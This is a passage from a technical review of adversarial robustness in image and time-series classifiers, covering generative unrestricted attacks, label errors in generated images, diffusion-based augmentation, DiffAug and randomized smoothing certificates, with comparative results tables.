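The idea became prominent as an attack. Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, used an AC-GAN, a generative adversarial network with an auxiliary classifier c that predicts the class of each image. To make a classifier f mistake an image of class y for class t, they minimised

$$-\log f(t\mid G(z,y))+\frac{\lambda_1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^m\max\big(|z_i-z_i^0|-\varepsilon,\,0\big)-\lambda_2\log c(y\mid G(z,y))$$

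The first term rewards images that cause the chosen mistake. The second penalises any movement beyond ε in each of the m numbers in the code, because otherwise the search might return the same image every time. The third rewards images that the auxiliary classifier still assigns to class y.

The attack worked on networks that resisted small perturbations well. The best published PGD attack fooled an adversarially trained network for handwritten digits on only 10.4% of images, but 85.2% of the generated attacks succeeded. Generated attacks also succeeded 84.2% of the time for house numbers and 91.1% for faces. The two kinds of attack are not directly comparable, since PGD could aim for any wrong label but make only small changes. Song, Kushman and colleagues did not train a defence.

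Later attacks use diffusion models. *AdvDiff* (2023) uses them instead of GANs because they train more stably and cover the data distribution better. *SD-NAE* (2023) changes only how the image generator Stable Diffusion represents the class word, such as "cat". One term of its loss rewards misclassification, and another limits the change so that the image still shows a cat. In *AdvDiffuser* (2023), Chen, Gao and colleagues argue that changing the latent codes of older generators loses high-level information and makes images look unnatural. They report FID scores two to three times lower than those of an earlier attack. *Diffusion-Based Adversarial Sample Generation for Improved Stealthiness and Controllability* (Xue, Araujo and colleagues, 2023) and *DiffAdvMAP* (Pan, Chen and Zhang, 2025) also present their methods as ways to generate attacks.

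Images that look more natural might make better training data, but fooling a classifier with them does not show that training on them helps. The retraining experiments described below use GANs or a variational autoencoder, so they cannot show whether training on images from diffusion models helps.

### When the image no longer matches its label

Any search for misclassified images also finds images with wrong labels. Suppose a generator makes 10,000 images, and 200 of them do not look like the requested class. A good classifier recognises what those 200 show, so it disagrees with all 200 intended labels. If it also misclassifies 1% of the other 9,800, that adds 98 real mistakes. The generator's errors then make up 67% of the 298 images that seem to fool the classifier, even though the generator got only 2% of its images wrong. Training on the intended labels would teach the classifier those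 errors.

Song, Kushman and colleagues paid people on Amazon Mechanical Turk to label the generated images. Five people labelled each image, and they could answer that it showed none of the classes. The majority vote matched the true label for 99.6% of genuine handwritten digits. For digits generated to fool two classifiers with certified defences, it matched the intended label 86.6% and 88.8% of the time. The match was lowest for the digit 1, at 48.3% and 57.3%. A training set that used the intended labels would therefore have the wrong label on about one image in eight, and on about half of the images intended as 1s.

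These failures occurred even though the search rewarded agreement with the auxiliary classifier. *AT-GAN* (2019) points out that an image can satisfy such a classifier without looking realistic to people, so the method still needs human checks.

Using a different classifier to check the labels would discard many valid images, including some of the hardest, because some images that fool one network also fool others. Song, Kushman and colleagues took digits that people had confirmed as valid and gave them to five other classifiers, which mislabelled between 5% and 23% of them. When the attack also added small pixel changes, the classifiers mislabelled between 15% and 37%. Wang and colleagues could safely filter ordinary generated images by keeping those that a classifier scored most confidently, but that filter would remove most of the images this method is meant to find.

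A better generator and a shorter search seem to reduce the problem. Poursaeed, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness and Generalization via Generative Adversarial Training*, searched the latent variables of StyleGAN and had three people label each of 4,800 images of scenes, cars and cats. The majority vote matched the intended label for 98.7% of the images with changes to style, such as layout or colour, and for 99.7% of those with changes only to fine detail. Their search stopped once the classifier was wrong, usually after two to ten steps, so it had few steps in which to change the image's true class.

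Neither study measured how often labels were wrong on CIFAR-10. Song, Kushman and colleagues avoided the dataset because its classes are harder for people to label, and even AutoAttack's small changes make some CIFAR-10 images invalid.

### Retraining on the images

Poursaeed and colleagues also trained classifiers on images generated by Song, Kushman and colleagues. Accuracy under the same attack rose from 12.8% to 84.5% on handwritten digits, from 14.9% to 86.4% on house numbers and from 16.2% to 85.9% on faces. Clean accuracy fell by 1.1 to 1.4 points. Poursaeed and colleagues attribute the drop partly to poor images, which the search produces because it requires two classifiers to disagree. Wrong labels could also contribute.

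A classifier can be highly accurate under the attack used in training and still be vulnerable to another. *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs* (2019) confirms that adversarial training quickly stops this attack, which uses a fixed generator. The same training failed against a generator fine-tuned to fool the classifier.

In *Achieving Robustness in the Wild via Adversarial Mixing with Disentangled Representations*, Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2019) limited the search to features that should not affect the label. Their method, AdvMix, first finds a StyleGAN code that reproduces each training photograph. It keeps the coarse part of the code, which controls features such as pose, and searches the fine part, which mainly controls colour, for the version that most increases the classifier's loss. This split depends on the task, because changing skin tone should not affect whether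 someone is smiling, but changing lip colour could affect whether they seem to be wearing lipstick.

Researchers trained a small network to detect smiles in CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs. To test it, they searched for StyleGAN variants of each test image that the network would misclassify.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under the StyleGAN attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90.22% | 18.60% |
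| Random fine styles | 90.36% | 23.51% |
| ℓ∞ attacks, 4/255 | 91.11% | 60.93% |
| ℓ∞ attacks, 8/255 | 89.29% | 56.19% |
| AdvMix | 92.29% | 74.55% |

The random styles came from the same generator, so the large difference between the second and last rows must come from searching for difficult styles. AdvMix also had the highest clean accuracy, and it raised clean accuracy over ordinary training on the three other facial attributes tested.

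An experiment with coloured digits shows that the search is most useful when the generator's training data is biased. When the generator was trained on all the colours equally, random colours gave 88.55% accuracy and AdvMix gave 85.07%. When 99.9% of its training digits were red, random colours gave only 53.56%, while AdvMix gave 85.00%. The search can find green and blue digits that a biased generator rarely produces by chance.

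Poursaeed and colleagues developed generative adversarial training (GAT), which changes both coarse and fine features of a StyleGAN image to make the classifier choose the class it had considered least likely. They discarded images that needed ten or more steps and trained on equal numbers of clean and adversarial images. The table compares a ten-class scene classifier trained this way with others trained against different attacks. AdvProp also trains on perturbed images but uses separate normalisation layers for clean and attacked images.

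| Training | Clean | GAT attack | PGD | Shifted pixels | Changed colours | Perceptual attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAT | 89.5% | 78.4% | 39.4% | 47.8% | 52.3% | 28.9% |
| PGD | 81.2% | 6.3% | 56.7% | 5.1% | 37.9% | 2.8% |
| AdvProp | 89.4% | 7.8% | 57.6% | 6.0% | 38.5% | 3.5% |
| Perceptual attack | 72.4% | 18.3% | 40.1% | 46.3% | 42.5% | 30.1% |

GAT did well against a wide range of attacks, most of them absent from its training. It also raised clean accuracy by 0.6 points, from 88.9% with ordinary training. Poursaeed and colleagues credit the realism of their images, since training on small pixel perturbations lowered clean accuracy even when they limited the attack to two steps. However, they did not train a classifier on ordinary StyleGAN images, so the gain could come from more varied data instead of the adversarial search.

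### Learning corruptions from pairs of images

Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, avoid much of the label problem by starting from real photographs. They trained a conditional variational autoencoder (CVAE), a network that compresses data into a short code and reconstructs it, on pairs of clean and corrupted images. Its decoder g turns a photograph x and a code z into a damaged version of that photograph. The attacker may then use any image in the set

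$$S(x)=\{g(z,x):\|z\|_2\le\varepsilon\}$$

The limit ε applies to the code, so it has no direct equivalent in pixel values. Codes near zero tend to give mild effects, and codes farther from zero can give fog, snow or frost. The label is more likely to be correct than with an image generated from scratch, although very heavy damage could still hide the object.

For CIFAR-10, the CVAE learned 12 types of blur, weather and digital corruption. Wong and Kolter then trained classifiers against PGD attacks in the CVAE's latent space. The table also shows accuracy on three corruptions absent from training, and accuracy under attack at two limits, which include half and three quarters of the corrupted validation images.

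| Training | Clean | Known corruptions | New corruptions | Attack, ε = 3.9 | Attack, ε = 10.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 67.0% | 68.1% | 17.8% | 10.1% |
| Original corrupted images | 90.6% | 87.7% | 85.0% | 37.2% | 17.8% |
| Random CVAE images | 94.5% | 90.5% | 89.6% | 63.3% | 43.4% |
| Adversarial CVAE images | 94.6% | 90.3% | 89.9% | 66.1% | 55.6% |

Training on random CVAE images provided nearly all the improvement in robustness to ordinary corruptions. Choosing the images that best fooled the classifier helped mainly against adversarial attacks, adding 12.2 points at the larger attack limit.

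In another experiment, a network identified materials in photographs under different lighting. Under ordinary lighting changes, its accuracy was 45.2% when trained on the original lighting variations, 41.5% with random CVAE images and 41.7% with adversarial ones. The loss therefore came from using CVAE images, not from searching for adversarial ones. The search helped under the strongest lighting attack, where accuracy was 27.1% with the original variations, 24.7% with random CVAE images and 35.4% with adversarial ones.

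### Warping time series

The same kind of search can work without a generative model. Lee, Kwon and Jo (2025), in *TADA*, stretch and compress recordings in time, choosing the warp that most increases the classifier's loss. For example, the warp might replace reading 100 with reading 103. Jumping from one whole position to the next gives no useful gradient, so they shift a short segment around each reading by changing its frequency components instead. A shift of δ positions in a segment of length L multiplies component k by

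$$e^{2\pi i k\delta/L}$$

This factor changes smoothly with δ, so the program can use gradients to find a harmful warp. It then converts each segment back and keeps the central value. The readings must stay in order, the ends of the recording must stay fixed, and no reading may move beyond a set limit.

Lee and colleagues trained on recordings from one source and tested on others, such as heart recordings from different collections or movement data from different devices. They measured performance with macro F1, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms and weights each class equally. TADA+ combines time warping with adversarial changes to the signal's amplitude.

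| Recordings | Ordinary training | TADA | TADA+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart (ECG) | 0.4625 | 0.4625 | 0.4708 |
| Brain (EEG) | 0.6115 | 0.6114 | 0.6214 |
| Movement | 0.5417 | 0.5323 | 0.5619 |

Time warping alone did not improve the average on any of the three types of data. Combining it with changes in height gave small gains on all three, but without repeated runs it is hard to tell how much of the gain was chance. Lee and colleagues tested only distribution shift, not resistance to attacks. Warping can also create wrong labels, since doctors diagnose some heart conditions from the timing of beats.

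### Do the gains carry over to ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks?

The most direct evidence is that a network trained with GAT had 39.4% accuracy under PGD, compared with 56.7% for a network trained against PGD. Poursaeed and colleagues do not state the perturbation budget for this test or give the accuracy of an undefended network, so it is unclear how much GAT helped. They also did not test with AutoAttack. On CIFAR-10, they report that GAT raised clean accuracy from 96.1% to 96.5% and accuracy under its own attack from 0% to 76.4%, but they give no results for ℓ∞ or ℓ2 attacks.

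Gowal, Qin and colleagues did not report how AdvMix performs under these attacks either. Gowal and colleagues, including two of the AdvMix researchers, later wrote in their 2021 study of ordinary generated images that such methods improve robustness to meaningful changes but not to norm-bounded perturbations. They made this point in a review of earlier work and did not test it. Wong and Kolter also warn that robustness to one kind of attack may not carry over to another.

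Training on generated images should do little to protect against pixel attacks, because a generator that makes realistic images rarely produces the faint, noise-like patterns these attacks add. Wong and Kolter found it difficult to make a CVAE imitate ℓ∞ perturbations of handwritten digits. Even its closest matches had more than twice the error of the closest matches for rotated, resized and shifted digits. GAT may keep some resistance to PGD because it also searches StyleGAN's noise variables, which change fine detail.

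Defences against perturbations also do not reliably protect against generated images. Training against ℓ∞ attacks helped the smile detector considerably, but it did not stop the attacks of Song, Kushman and colleagues. When Poursaeed and colleagues tested a classifier with a certified defence against ℓ2 perturbations, its accuracy fell from 63.1% on clean images to 21.7% on generated images with altered styles.

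A classifier may therefore need to train against both kinds of change. Song, Kushman and colleagues already had an attack that combines them:

$$G(z,y)+\varepsilon\tanh(\tau)$$

The search adjusts the latent code z and a pixel pattern τ together, and the tanh function keeps every pixel change below ε. DM-AT searches only for pixel changes to a fixed generated image. To find out whether the latent search improves robustness, researchers could train two identical networks with ε = 8/255, one on ordinary generated images and the other on images chosen to fool it, and test both with AutoAttack.

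## Do realistic edits and partly denoised images make classifiers more robust?

Semantic augmentation uses a diffusion model to change the background, weather, pose or style of a training photograph while keeping its class, so a frog on a leaf might become a frog in the snow. These edits need no classifier to guide them, unlike edits optimised to fool one. Some of them make classifiers better at recognising damaged or unusual images, and a related method that removes noise in a single step also raises certified accuracy. Researchers have hardly tested any of these methods against strong attacks.

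### Adding some noise and taking it away again

Pictures generated from a text prompt alone often differ from the training data in ways that make them less useful. Most methods therefore start from a real photograph, according to Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion-Based Data Augmentation for Image Recognition*. The most widely used technique, SDEdit, adds noise to the photograph for only part of the usual process and then removes it. A strength setting s between 0 and 1 determines how far the noising goes:

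$$x_{sT}=\sqrt{\bar\alpha}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha}\,\epsilon$$

Here x₀ is the photograph, T is the total number of noising steps and ε is standard normal noise. As s increases, ᾱ falls from nearly 1 towards 0. If ᾱ is 0.36, for example, the program multiplies every value in the photograph by 0.6 and adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.8.

A full pipeline has five steps:

1. **Prepare the generator.** Most methods use Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model trained on hundreds of millions of captioned images. It can draw a common animal, but often fails on a particular species such as the sage thrasher. For such classes, researchers first teach it a new word or fine-tune a small set of added weights.
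2. **Add noise.** Stable Diffusion compresses the photograph into a latent code, and the program adds noise to the code up to strength s.
3. **Denoise with a prompt.** A prompt such as "a photo of a frog in the snow" steers the result.
4. **Filter.** A classifier can reject images that no longer look like frogs, although a strict filter also rejects unusual frogs.
5. **Label and mix.** The new image keeps the label "frog". Some methods add it to the training set, and others swap it for the original with a fixed probability.

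A higher strength setting produces more varied images but also more label errors. Suppose again that frogs are numbers around 2 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and trucks are equally common numbers around −2. The method adds noise to a frog at exactly 2, then samples a plausible clean number. With a noise level of 0.1, the new frogs have a standard deviation of only 0.14, so they all resemble the original. With a noise level of 1, their standard deviation is 0.49, almost the same as for real frogs. But this noise also pushes the frog below zero, where a truck is more likely, 2.3% of the time. A noise level of 2 pushes it below zero 16% of the time and adds almost no further variety.

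Unlike this example, photographs have features of many sizes. A little noise hides only fine texture, while more noise also hides the pose and background, so variety keeps growing over a wider range of noise levels. The prompt reduces label errors by steering the image back towards the right class, but the model does not always follow it.

### Semantic edits and clean accuracy

*Semantic Data Augmentation with Generative Models* (Shivashankar and Miller, 2023) combined three kinds of edit. The first converts a photograph into a latent code, adds a little noise to the code, and converts it back into a similar picture. The second is partial noising, with new words for unfamiliar classes. The third, inpainting, regenerates only a chosen part of the picture, such as everything except the main object.

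On CIFAR with only 5% of the training images, the latent noise gave 77.5% clean accuracy, compared with 73.4% for mixup and 64.1% for classical augmentation. With all the training images, the latent noise gave 96.7%, mixup 95.9% and classical augmentation 95.2%. The figures for mixup and other rival methods come from earlier papers, so the small differences on the full set could be due to different training settings.

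On ImageNet, accuracy stayed level or rose slightly when about 20% of the images were synthetic, but fell substantially when more than 40% were. Shivashankar and Miller attribute the drop to differences between real and generated images. They report no tests on attacked or corrupted images, so their results show only that semantic edits can improve clean accuracy, mainly when photographs are scarce.

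*DIFFUSEMIX* (Islam, Zaheer and colleagues, 2024) limits the damage a bad edit can do by keeping half of the original picture. It edits the picture with InstructPix2Pix, a diffusion model that follows written instructions. The instructions resemble photo filters, such as "snowy", "sunset" and "watercolor art", and change the picture's appearance without altering its structure much. The method then joins half of the original to the other half of the edited version and blends the result with a fractal pattern, weighted 80% to 20%.

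DiffuseMix raised the clean accuracy of an 18-layer network on CIFAR-100 from 76.33% to 82.50%, and that of a ResNet-50 on ImageNet from 75.97% to 78.64%. Keeping half of each original image improved accuracy. On a dataset of car models, training on the original photographs gave 85.52%, training on the edited images alone gave 87.63%, joining half of each original to half of its edited version gave 90.59%, and adding the fractals gave 91.26%. On a dataset of flowers, training on the edited images alone gave lower accuracy than training on the originals.

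Islam and colleagues also claim greater adversarial robustness, based on tests with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). This attack takes a single step of PGD, which makes it much weaker than AutoAttack. A comparison with *Puzzle Mix* (2020), an earlier paper on mixing images, shows a more serious problem with their results. The table gives error rates on CIFAR-100 for the same type of 18-layer network.

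| Training | "FGSM error" in DiffuseMix | Clean error in Puzzle Mix | FGSM error in Puzzle Mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 23.67% | 23.67% | 88.89% |
| Mixup | 23.16% | 23.16% | 70.09% |
| CutMix | 23.20% | 23.20% | 86.38% |
| Puzzle Mix | 19.62% | 19.62% | 79.47% |

Islam and colleagues seem to have copied these rival methods' clean errors instead of their errors under attack. The 17.38% error they report for DiffuseMix is slightly lower than the 17.50% implied by its clean accuracy, so it is probably a clean error too. The comparison therefore provides no evidence that DiffuseMix resists attacks.

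### What generated ImageNet images do for shifted test sets

Two studies from 2023 suggested that generated images could improve large-scale classification. Azizi and colleagues improved clean accuracy by adding images from Imagen, a text-to-image model, to ImageNet. Bansal and Grover used Stable Diffusion with varied prompts to make 1.3 million ImageNet-style images, which helped classifiers on shifted test sets.

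In *DiffAug*, Sastry, Dumpala and Oore (2024) later retested Bansal and Grover's images by fine-tuning a ResNet-50 on a mix of real and generated images. ImageNet-C contains 15 kinds of corruption, used here at the highest severity. ImageNet-R contains paintings, cartoons and other renditions of ImageNet objects, and ImageNet-Sketch contains drawings.

| Training images | ImageNet | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
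|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real only | 76.15% | 17.87% | 36.16% | 24.09% |
| Real and Stable Diffusion | 75.47% | 17.58% | 49.28% | 35.45% |

The generated images greatly improved accuracy on renditions and sketches but not on corrupted images, and they slightly lowered accuracy on clean images. The gain probably comes from Stable Diffusion's training data, a huge web collection that includes many drawings and paintings of the same objects.

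Generators trained only on ImageNet gave no such benefit. Sastry and colleagues used them to make four sets of 50,000 images, and with each set, accuracy on ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R stayed within about half a percentage point of the original network's. This is a weak test, because 50,000 images add only about 4% to ImageNet. The result agrees with that of Bansal and Grover, who, according to Sastry and colleagues, found limited benefit from an ImageNet-only generator.

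### DiffAug: one step of noise and one of denoising

DiffAug uses a diffusion model without generating complete images. For each training photograph, the program picks a random noise level, adds that much noise in one step, and applies the score network s once:

$$\hat x_t=x_t+\sigma(t)^2\,s_\theta(x_t,t)$$

The result is the denoised estimate, an average of possible clean images. The classifier p then trains on it with the original label y:

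$$L=\mathbb{E}\big[-\log p_\phi(y\mid\hat x_t)\big]$$

The program adds this loss to the ordinary loss on the training images. Sastry and colleagues used a diffusion model trained only on ImageNet, so the method uses no outside photographs. One evaluation per image takes little enough compute to run during training.

At high noise levels, the denoised estimate often no longer looks like its original class. For example, some pictures made from a photograph of a dog look like buildings. Sastry and colleagues argue that these wrong labels do little harm because the pictures are visibly poor. In the example with frogs near 2 and trucks near −2, suppose noise moves a frog to 0. One denoising step leaves it at 0, an average that looks like neither class. Full random sampling would end near 2 or −2, and half the time it would produce a clear truck labelled "frog". A classifier can learn to be less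 confident about poor images, but it has no way to detect that a clear truck is mislabelled.

In an experiment that supports this argument, Sastry and colleagues replaced the usual denoising step with one from a more advanced solver, which gave somewhat sharper images. For a network already trained with AugMix, another augmentation method, the usual step raised accuracy on corrupted images from 26.72% to 29.47%, while the sharper images lowered it to 22.96%. Label errors still had to be handled, because training vision transformers directly on the denoised images significantly lowered clean accuracy unless the labels were softened, for example with mixup.

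### Combining DiffAug with AugMix and DeepAugment

AugMix applies random sequences of simple edits to a photograph and blends the results with the original. Its loss also rewards consistent predictions. If p is the network's prediction for the original, and p₁ and p₂ are its predictions for two AugMix versions, the additional term is

$$\mathrm{JS}=\tfrac13\big[\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,m)+\mathrm{KL}(p_1\,\|\,m)+\mathrm{KL}(p_2\,\|\,m)\big],\qquad m=\tfrac13(p+p_1+p_2)$$

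This term is zero when all three predictions agree and grows as they diverge. In the *Puzzle Mix* experiments, AugMix lowered a wide network's error on corrupted CIFAR-100 images from 49.08% to 32.22%. It helped less against FGSM attacks at 8/255, where the error was 63.92% after ordinary training and 55.59% with AugMix.

DeepAugment passes a photograph through a network that reproduces images, and disturbs the network's internal features as it runs. The output shows the same object with distortions that would be hard to design by hand.

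Sastry and colleagues combined DiffAug with AugMix and DeepAugment by adding its loss to each method's loss. They fine-tuned the published networks from both methods for ten epochs. The table shows accuracy on clean ImageNet images and on ImageNet-C at the highest severity.

| Network and other augmentation | Clean, without DiffAug | Clean, with DiffAug | Corrupted, without DiffAug | Corrupted, with DiffAug |
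|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard | 76.15% | 75.95% | 17.87% | 20.87% |
| ResNet-50, AugMix | 77.53% | 77.34% | 26.72% | 29.47% |
| ResNet-50, DeepAugment | 76.65% | 76.51% | 31.93% | 33.78% |
| ResNet-50, both | 75.81% | 75.66% | 39.52% | 41.24% |
| Vision transformer, standard | 83.71% | 83.59% | 50.75% | 52.78% |

DiffAug improved accuracy on corrupted images by about two to three points in every case and lowered clean accuracy by at most 0.2 points. AugMix and DeepAugment helped much more, but DiffAug still improved accuracy when the network already used both. DiffAug's average gain was largest for blur, at 4.9 points, and under one point for digital corruptions such as compression.

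Applying the same process to test images helped more. The program denoises copies of each test image from several noise levels and averages the classifier's predictions. This raised the accuracy of the standard ResNet-50 trained with DiffAug from 20.87% to 32.22% on corrupted images, but lowered its accuracy on clean images from 75.95% to 75.07%. Without DiffAug training, the same averaging lowered accuracy on clean images by almost five percentage points.

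Gains were smaller and less consistent on shifted test sets. Without averaging, DiffAug added about 1.4 points on ImageNet-R for the standard ResNet-50 and the transformer, but less than half a point for networks trained with AugMix or DeepAugment. On ImageNet-A, a set of difficult natural photographs, the transformer's accuracy fell from 39.81% to 39.35%.

### Generated images in the style of paintings

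Adding ordinary generated images does little for corruption robustness, but applying random painting styles to them helps much more. Siedel, Regmi and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness*, using the million EDM images that Wang and colleagues released for each dataset. They applied styles from 1,000 paintings to both photographs and generated images.

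The style transfer changes the mean μ and standard deviation σ of features inside an image network:

$$\mathrm{AdaIN}(c,s)=\sigma(s)\,\frac{c-\mu(c)}{\sigma(c)}+\mu(s)$$

Here c stands for the features of the picture and s for those of the painting. If a feature has mean 4 and standard deviation 2 in the picture, and mean 10 and standard deviation 3 in the painting, a value of 6 becomes 3 × (6 − 4)/2 + 10 = 13. A second network turns the new features back into an image that keeps the object's shape but has the painting's colours and textures.

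Siedel and colleagues also used TrivialAugment, which applies one simple edit at random. The table shows how each component affected a small wide residual network. The last two columns give accuracy on corrupted images.

| Training | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, corrupted | TinyImageNet, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flips and crops | 77.43% | 48.84% | 24.61% |
| With generated images | 80.26% | 51.96% | 33.74% |
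| With style transfer | 78.94% | 62.27% | 34.82% |
| With generated images and style transfer | 81.25% | 63.69% | 39.23% |
| With style transfer and TrivialAugment | 82.09% | 70.10% | 44.41% |
| With all three | 82.40% | 71.56% | 48.00% |

On CIFAR-100, most of the improvement came from style transfer and TrivialAugment. Adding generated images to these two raised corruption accuracy by only 1.46 points. The gain on TinyImageNet was larger, at 3.59 points, but much of it may come from photographs outside that dataset, because the generator used for it was trained on ImageNet.

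In the best mixture, generated images made up about half of the training data on CIFAR and 60% on TinyImageNet. Stylising the generated images more often than the photographs helped. Photographs worked best at full style strength, and generated images at a random strength between 0.1 and 1. Siedel and colleagues warn that they probably overestimated the best share of generated images, because they tuned it on photographs from the generator's training data.

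Stylising the generated images made their FID much worse but improved the classifiers. On CIFAR-100, FID rose from 3.32 with no stylised images to 9.55 when 40% were stylised and 13.06 when half were. Clean accuracy peaked at 40% and corruption accuracy at 50%. Siedel and colleagues conclude that FID alone is a poor guide to the value of training images. They suggest that style transfer replaces the unrealistic textures of generated images, so the network relies more on shapes. The result is weaker evidence on whether FID can rank generators, because any strong edit moves images away from the originals, even if it makes them better training data.

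After 600 epochs, the study's best networks reached 93.54% accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images and 74.90% on corrupted CIFAR-100 images. NoisyMix, the previous leader, reached 92.80% and 72.78% after the same number of epochs. NoisyMix and the other top RobustBench entries for corruption robustness use only rule-based edits, unlike the leaders for ℓ∞ attacks. Style transfer made each epoch take about 2.7 times as long as an epoch of basic training.

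### Certificates from noisy copies

Randomized smoothing turns an ordinary classifier into one with provable robustness. The program adds Gaussian noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy, and returns the most common answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that if one class wins a share p of the votes, with p above one half, no perturbation with an ℓ2 norm below R can change the answer:

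$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ⁻¹ converts a share into the matching number of standard deviations on a normal curve. The formula follows from the worst case, in which a perturbation of size r moves the centre of the noisy copies by r and lowers the winning share to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ). This share stays above one half as long as r is smaller than R.

Suppose σ is 0.5 and 9,000 of 10,000 noisy copies get the label "frog". A different random sample could give a slightly lower share, so the program calculates a lower limit of about 89% at 99.9% confidence. The radius is 0.5 × Φ⁻¹(0.89) = 0.5 × 1.23, or about 0.61. An attack of size 0.4 could lower the share labeled "frog" to about 67%, but it would still be the most common label.

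More noise increases the radius only if the classifier can still recognise the copies. With σ at 1 and a lower limit of 70%, for example, the radius is 0.52. Ordinary classifiers do badly on noisy images, so diffusion denoised smoothing (Carlini et al., 2023) uses one step of a diffusion model to denoise each copy before classifying it. The proof treats the denoiser and classifier as a single function, so the certificate is valid even if the denoiser works poorly. A better denoiser only makes the classifier more likely to give the copies the same label.

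DiffAug trains on the same kind of image as these denoised copies, so it should help here. Sastry and colleagues tested this on 1,000 ImageNet images with a vision transformer, using the best of three noise levels for each radius.

| ℓ2 radius | Certified accuracy without DiffAug | Certified accuracy with DiffAug |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 36.30% | 40.30% |
| 1.0 | 25.50% | 32.50% |
| 1.5 | 16.72% | 23.62% |
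| 2.0 | 14.10% | 19.40% |
| 3.0 | 8.10% | 11.00% |

With 1,000 images, each figure has a standard error of about 0.9 to 1.6 points, so the seven-point gain at a radius of 1 is well established, but the smaller gains are less certain.

The certificate covers every ℓ2 perturbation within the radius. It applies to the vote over noisy copies, not to the classifier used on its own, and there is a small chance that random sampling has made the radius too large. It does not cover fog, rotation or a change of background unless the pixel changes stay within the radius.

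The radii are small compared with the usual ℓ∞ budget. A 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 values, and changing each by 4/255 gives an ℓ2 norm of about 6.1, twice the largest radius in the table. Certification is also slow, because Sastry and colleagues classified 10,000 noisy copies of each image.

### Which kinds of robustness have been tested?

Apart from certification, the only direct evidence of how DiffAug handles attacks comes from DiffAttack, which uses Stable Diffusion to make adversarial examples without a fixed limit on pixel changes. Sastry and colleagues generated the examples against a different network, then tested their own classifiers on them. Accuracy was 61.1% for a standard ResNet-50 and 60.2% with DiffAug training alone, but rose to 71.0% with averaging over denoised copies. An attack that directly targeted both the classifier and its denoising step would probably do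 more damage.

| Kind of test | Evidence | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | Shivashankar and Miller; DiffuseMix | Gains, largest with few photographs |
| Corruptions | DiffAug; stylised images | Gains on every dataset tested |
| Shifted test sets | Stable Diffusion images; DiffAug | Large gains on renditions with outside data, small or mixed gains with DiffAug |
| Certified ℓ2 accuracy | DiffAug with denoised smoothing | Gains of about three to seven points |
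| Attacks made for another network | DiffAug with averaging | Gain of about ten points for a ResNet-50 |
| AutoAttack | None | No result |

The missing AutoAttack results matter because none of the methods in the table was combined with full adversarial training. Sastry and colleagues suggest combining DiffAug with it in future work. The benefit could disappear if the training set already includes many generated images, as happened with CutMix and other classical edits.

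## Do neural SDEs make classifiers more robust?

A neural SDE could make a classifier more robust in two ways. It could generate extra training data, as a diffusion model does, or it could be the classifier itself, with random noise added in its layers. We can infer little about one use from results on the other, because generated data affect only training, while a noisy classifier can still be random during an attack. That randomness makes its robust accuracy hard to measure.

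### Neural SDEs as a source of training data

Diffusion models are neural SDEs in the broad sense, so the gains from diffusion images on CIFAR-10 show that one kind of neural SDE can produce useful training data. They do not show this for neural SDEs that also learn their noise term, such as latent SDEs and SDEs trained as GANs. A direct test would train a classifier on samples from one of these models and then attack it. Kidger and colleagues tested how well generated series train a forecasting model, and Xu and colleagues tested how closely predicted series match real ones. Neither test involved an attacker, so the results are not evidence of adversarial robustness.

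The nearest experiment uses an ordinary differential equation (ODE), which has no noise term. Sarkar, Raj and Iyengar (2019), in *ODE guided Neural Data Augmentation Techniques for Time Series Data*, trained a small network to estimate how fast a recording z is rising or falling at each moment. They then shifted each reading by that rate, up to a limit β:

$$z_{\text{aug}}(t)=z(t)+\mathrm{clamp}\Big(\frac{dz}{dt},\,-\beta,\,\beta\Big)$$

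The recordings span about 6 units, and β is 0.33. If a reading is 1.20 and the recording is falling at a rate of 0.1, the new reading is 1.10. If it is rising at 0.5, β limits the change to 0.33 and the new reading is 1.53. Adding the rate of change once gives roughly the value one time unit later, so the edit resembles a small shift in time. The equation edits real recordings rather than generating new ones.

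A stronger version takes only the size of each shift from the equation and uses the gradient of a classifier to choose a direction that raises the classifier's loss. This amounts to adversarial training on examples made in advance. Sarkar and colleagues also tried random directions, and a separate method that changes only the weaker frequencies in a recording, without a differential equation.

They trained the same residual network on eight public datasets, including hand gestures and insect wingbeats. They attacked it with the single-step FGSM and with the basic iterative method (BIM), which takes several smaller steps. The table gives the average accuracy over the eight datasets.

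| Training data | Clean | FGSM | BIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original recordings | 76.5% | 20.8% | 11.2% |
| Shifts along the learned rate of change | 77.0% | 31.3% | 20.3% |
| Shifts in random directions | 75.0% | 32.8% | 22.5% |
| Changes to weak frequencies | 76.5% | 29.3% | 19.0% |
| Shifts chosen with the classifier's gradient | 77.6% | 57.2% | 45.0% |

The direction learned by the equation was no better than a random one under attack, and the frequency method did almost as well. Most of the improvement came from the classifier's gradient, so the experiment supports adversarial training more than differential equations. The attacks are much weaker than AutoAttack, and the scores in the first row come from an earlier paper.

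### Random edits during testing

*Lightweight Defense Against Adversarial Attacks in Time Series Classification* (Han, 2025) placed an augmentation step in front of the classifier and kept it on during testing. Four of the five edits are random: adding uniform noise to some readings, adding Gaussian noise to all of them, setting scattered readings to zero, and setting short stretches to zero. The fifth smooths the recording. One defence picks an edit at random each time the network runs. Another trains six networks, one for each edit and one without any, and averages their outputs.

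The table gives results for InceptionTime, a standard time-series network, on the 128 datasets of a public archive. The attacker could change each reading by up to 0.1.

| Defence | Clean | FGSM | BIM | PGD | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
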